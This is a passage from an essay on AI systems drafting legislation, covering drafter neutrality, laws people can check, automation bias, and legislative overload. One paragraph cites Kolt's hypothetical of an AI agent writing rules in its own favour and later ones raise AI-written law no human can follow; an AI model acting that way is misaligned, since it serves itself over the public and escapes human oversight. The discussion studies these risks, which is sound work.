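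An AI drafter's neutrality is most clearly in doubt when the bill is about AI. Kolt warns that an AI agent with influence over the rules that apply to it could write them in its own favour, for example by loosening cryptocurrency regulations to make its own online transactions easier. AI has already helped to write its own rules in a mild and open way. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping to write the document that guides Claude's behaviour, and says that they often supplied first drafts. People with a stake in a law have always helped to write it, but their opponents used other drafters. If both sides use AI systems with the same interest, nobody may argue against that interest.

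*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the circularity of AI writing the laws that control AI. As one response, it considers limiting AI's role in lawmaking and ensuring that people can still make the important decisions. For bills about AI, these safeguards would have to cover the drafting as well as the vote, or legislators could still approve an AI system's choices without recognising them.

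### Text that people can check

Few members of Congress could follow all of the 2025 budget bill, but aides and outside specialists together could. For a century, members have relied on someone with the right training being able to understand each clause. An AI system might write law that no human expert can follow in a reasonable time. Kolt also imagines rules that change from moment to moment, and standards of care that no person could meet, such as a duty to guard against an enormous number of risks.

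If AI systems drafted laws that no person understood, the human precedent would do almost nothing to reassure legislators, because every safeguard in it depends on someone who understands the text. AI systems could check one another, a method researchers call scalable oversight, but legislators would then need a reason to trust the checker. Legislators can avoid this problem by refusing to pass what their experts can't explain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring that AI systems or their outputs be easy for people to understand, but admit that competition gives everyone a motive to evade such limits.

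The problem is less severe for now, because chatbots write bills in ordinary legal English and the House's lawyers have found their errors. But people often fail to check work they are able to check. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans, in which excessive trust in the AI system accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help. People do not always defer, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits.

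### More readers and more bills

AI may help outsiders who read bills and complain, and here the precedent looks stronger. State governors and professional gamblers could find the clauses that hurt them because they had specialists or a great deal at stake. A scattered group, such as the owners of firms with about 60 employees, had little chance of noticing a relevant definition in time. A chatbot could now read a bill in minutes and tell each owner whether it covers her firm. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes tools that explain a law's main points to citizens and let them help identify the key issues in a bill.

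A complaint helps only if somebody acts on it, and Niu's better evidence on this comes from two scandals in countries with advanced digital government. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove they did not owe it. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag supposed fraud in childcare benefits, and officials who could in theory have reviewed the cases rarely overcame the presumption of guilt. In both countries the harm went on for a long time before the government accepted that it was wrong. These systems applied policy and did not draft laws, but the scandals show that victims who know exactly what has happened to them can still fail to get a hearing.

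Drafters gain real authority when legislators are overloaded or rushed, and AI can make both problems worse. Until now, the labour of writing has limited how many bills and amendments a lobbyist could produce overnight. AI largely removes that limit, but members have no more time to read than before. The number of votes a legislature can hold still limits how many laws it passes, but leaders can put far more text into each one. They can also waive waiting periods, as House leaders did in 2025. The human precedent is falsely reassuring on this point because it comes from a time when drafting was slow.

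AI might help members sort the extra text, but a person who has to review a lot quickly tends to approve all of it. To counter this, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that reviewers have a manageable workload, record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also proposes that someone audit a sample of their approvals.

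A legislature could adopt these remedies without new technology. Members could write down what a clause should do before anyone drafts it, and staff could later compare a random sample of clauses with those notes. Wisconsin's drafters worked from such notes in the 1910s, but chatbots do not require detailed instructions. Rabanos and Spaić report that Ramiro Rosário's prompt for the Porto Alegre ordinance on water meters was 49 words long and that ChatGPT supplied the remaining details.
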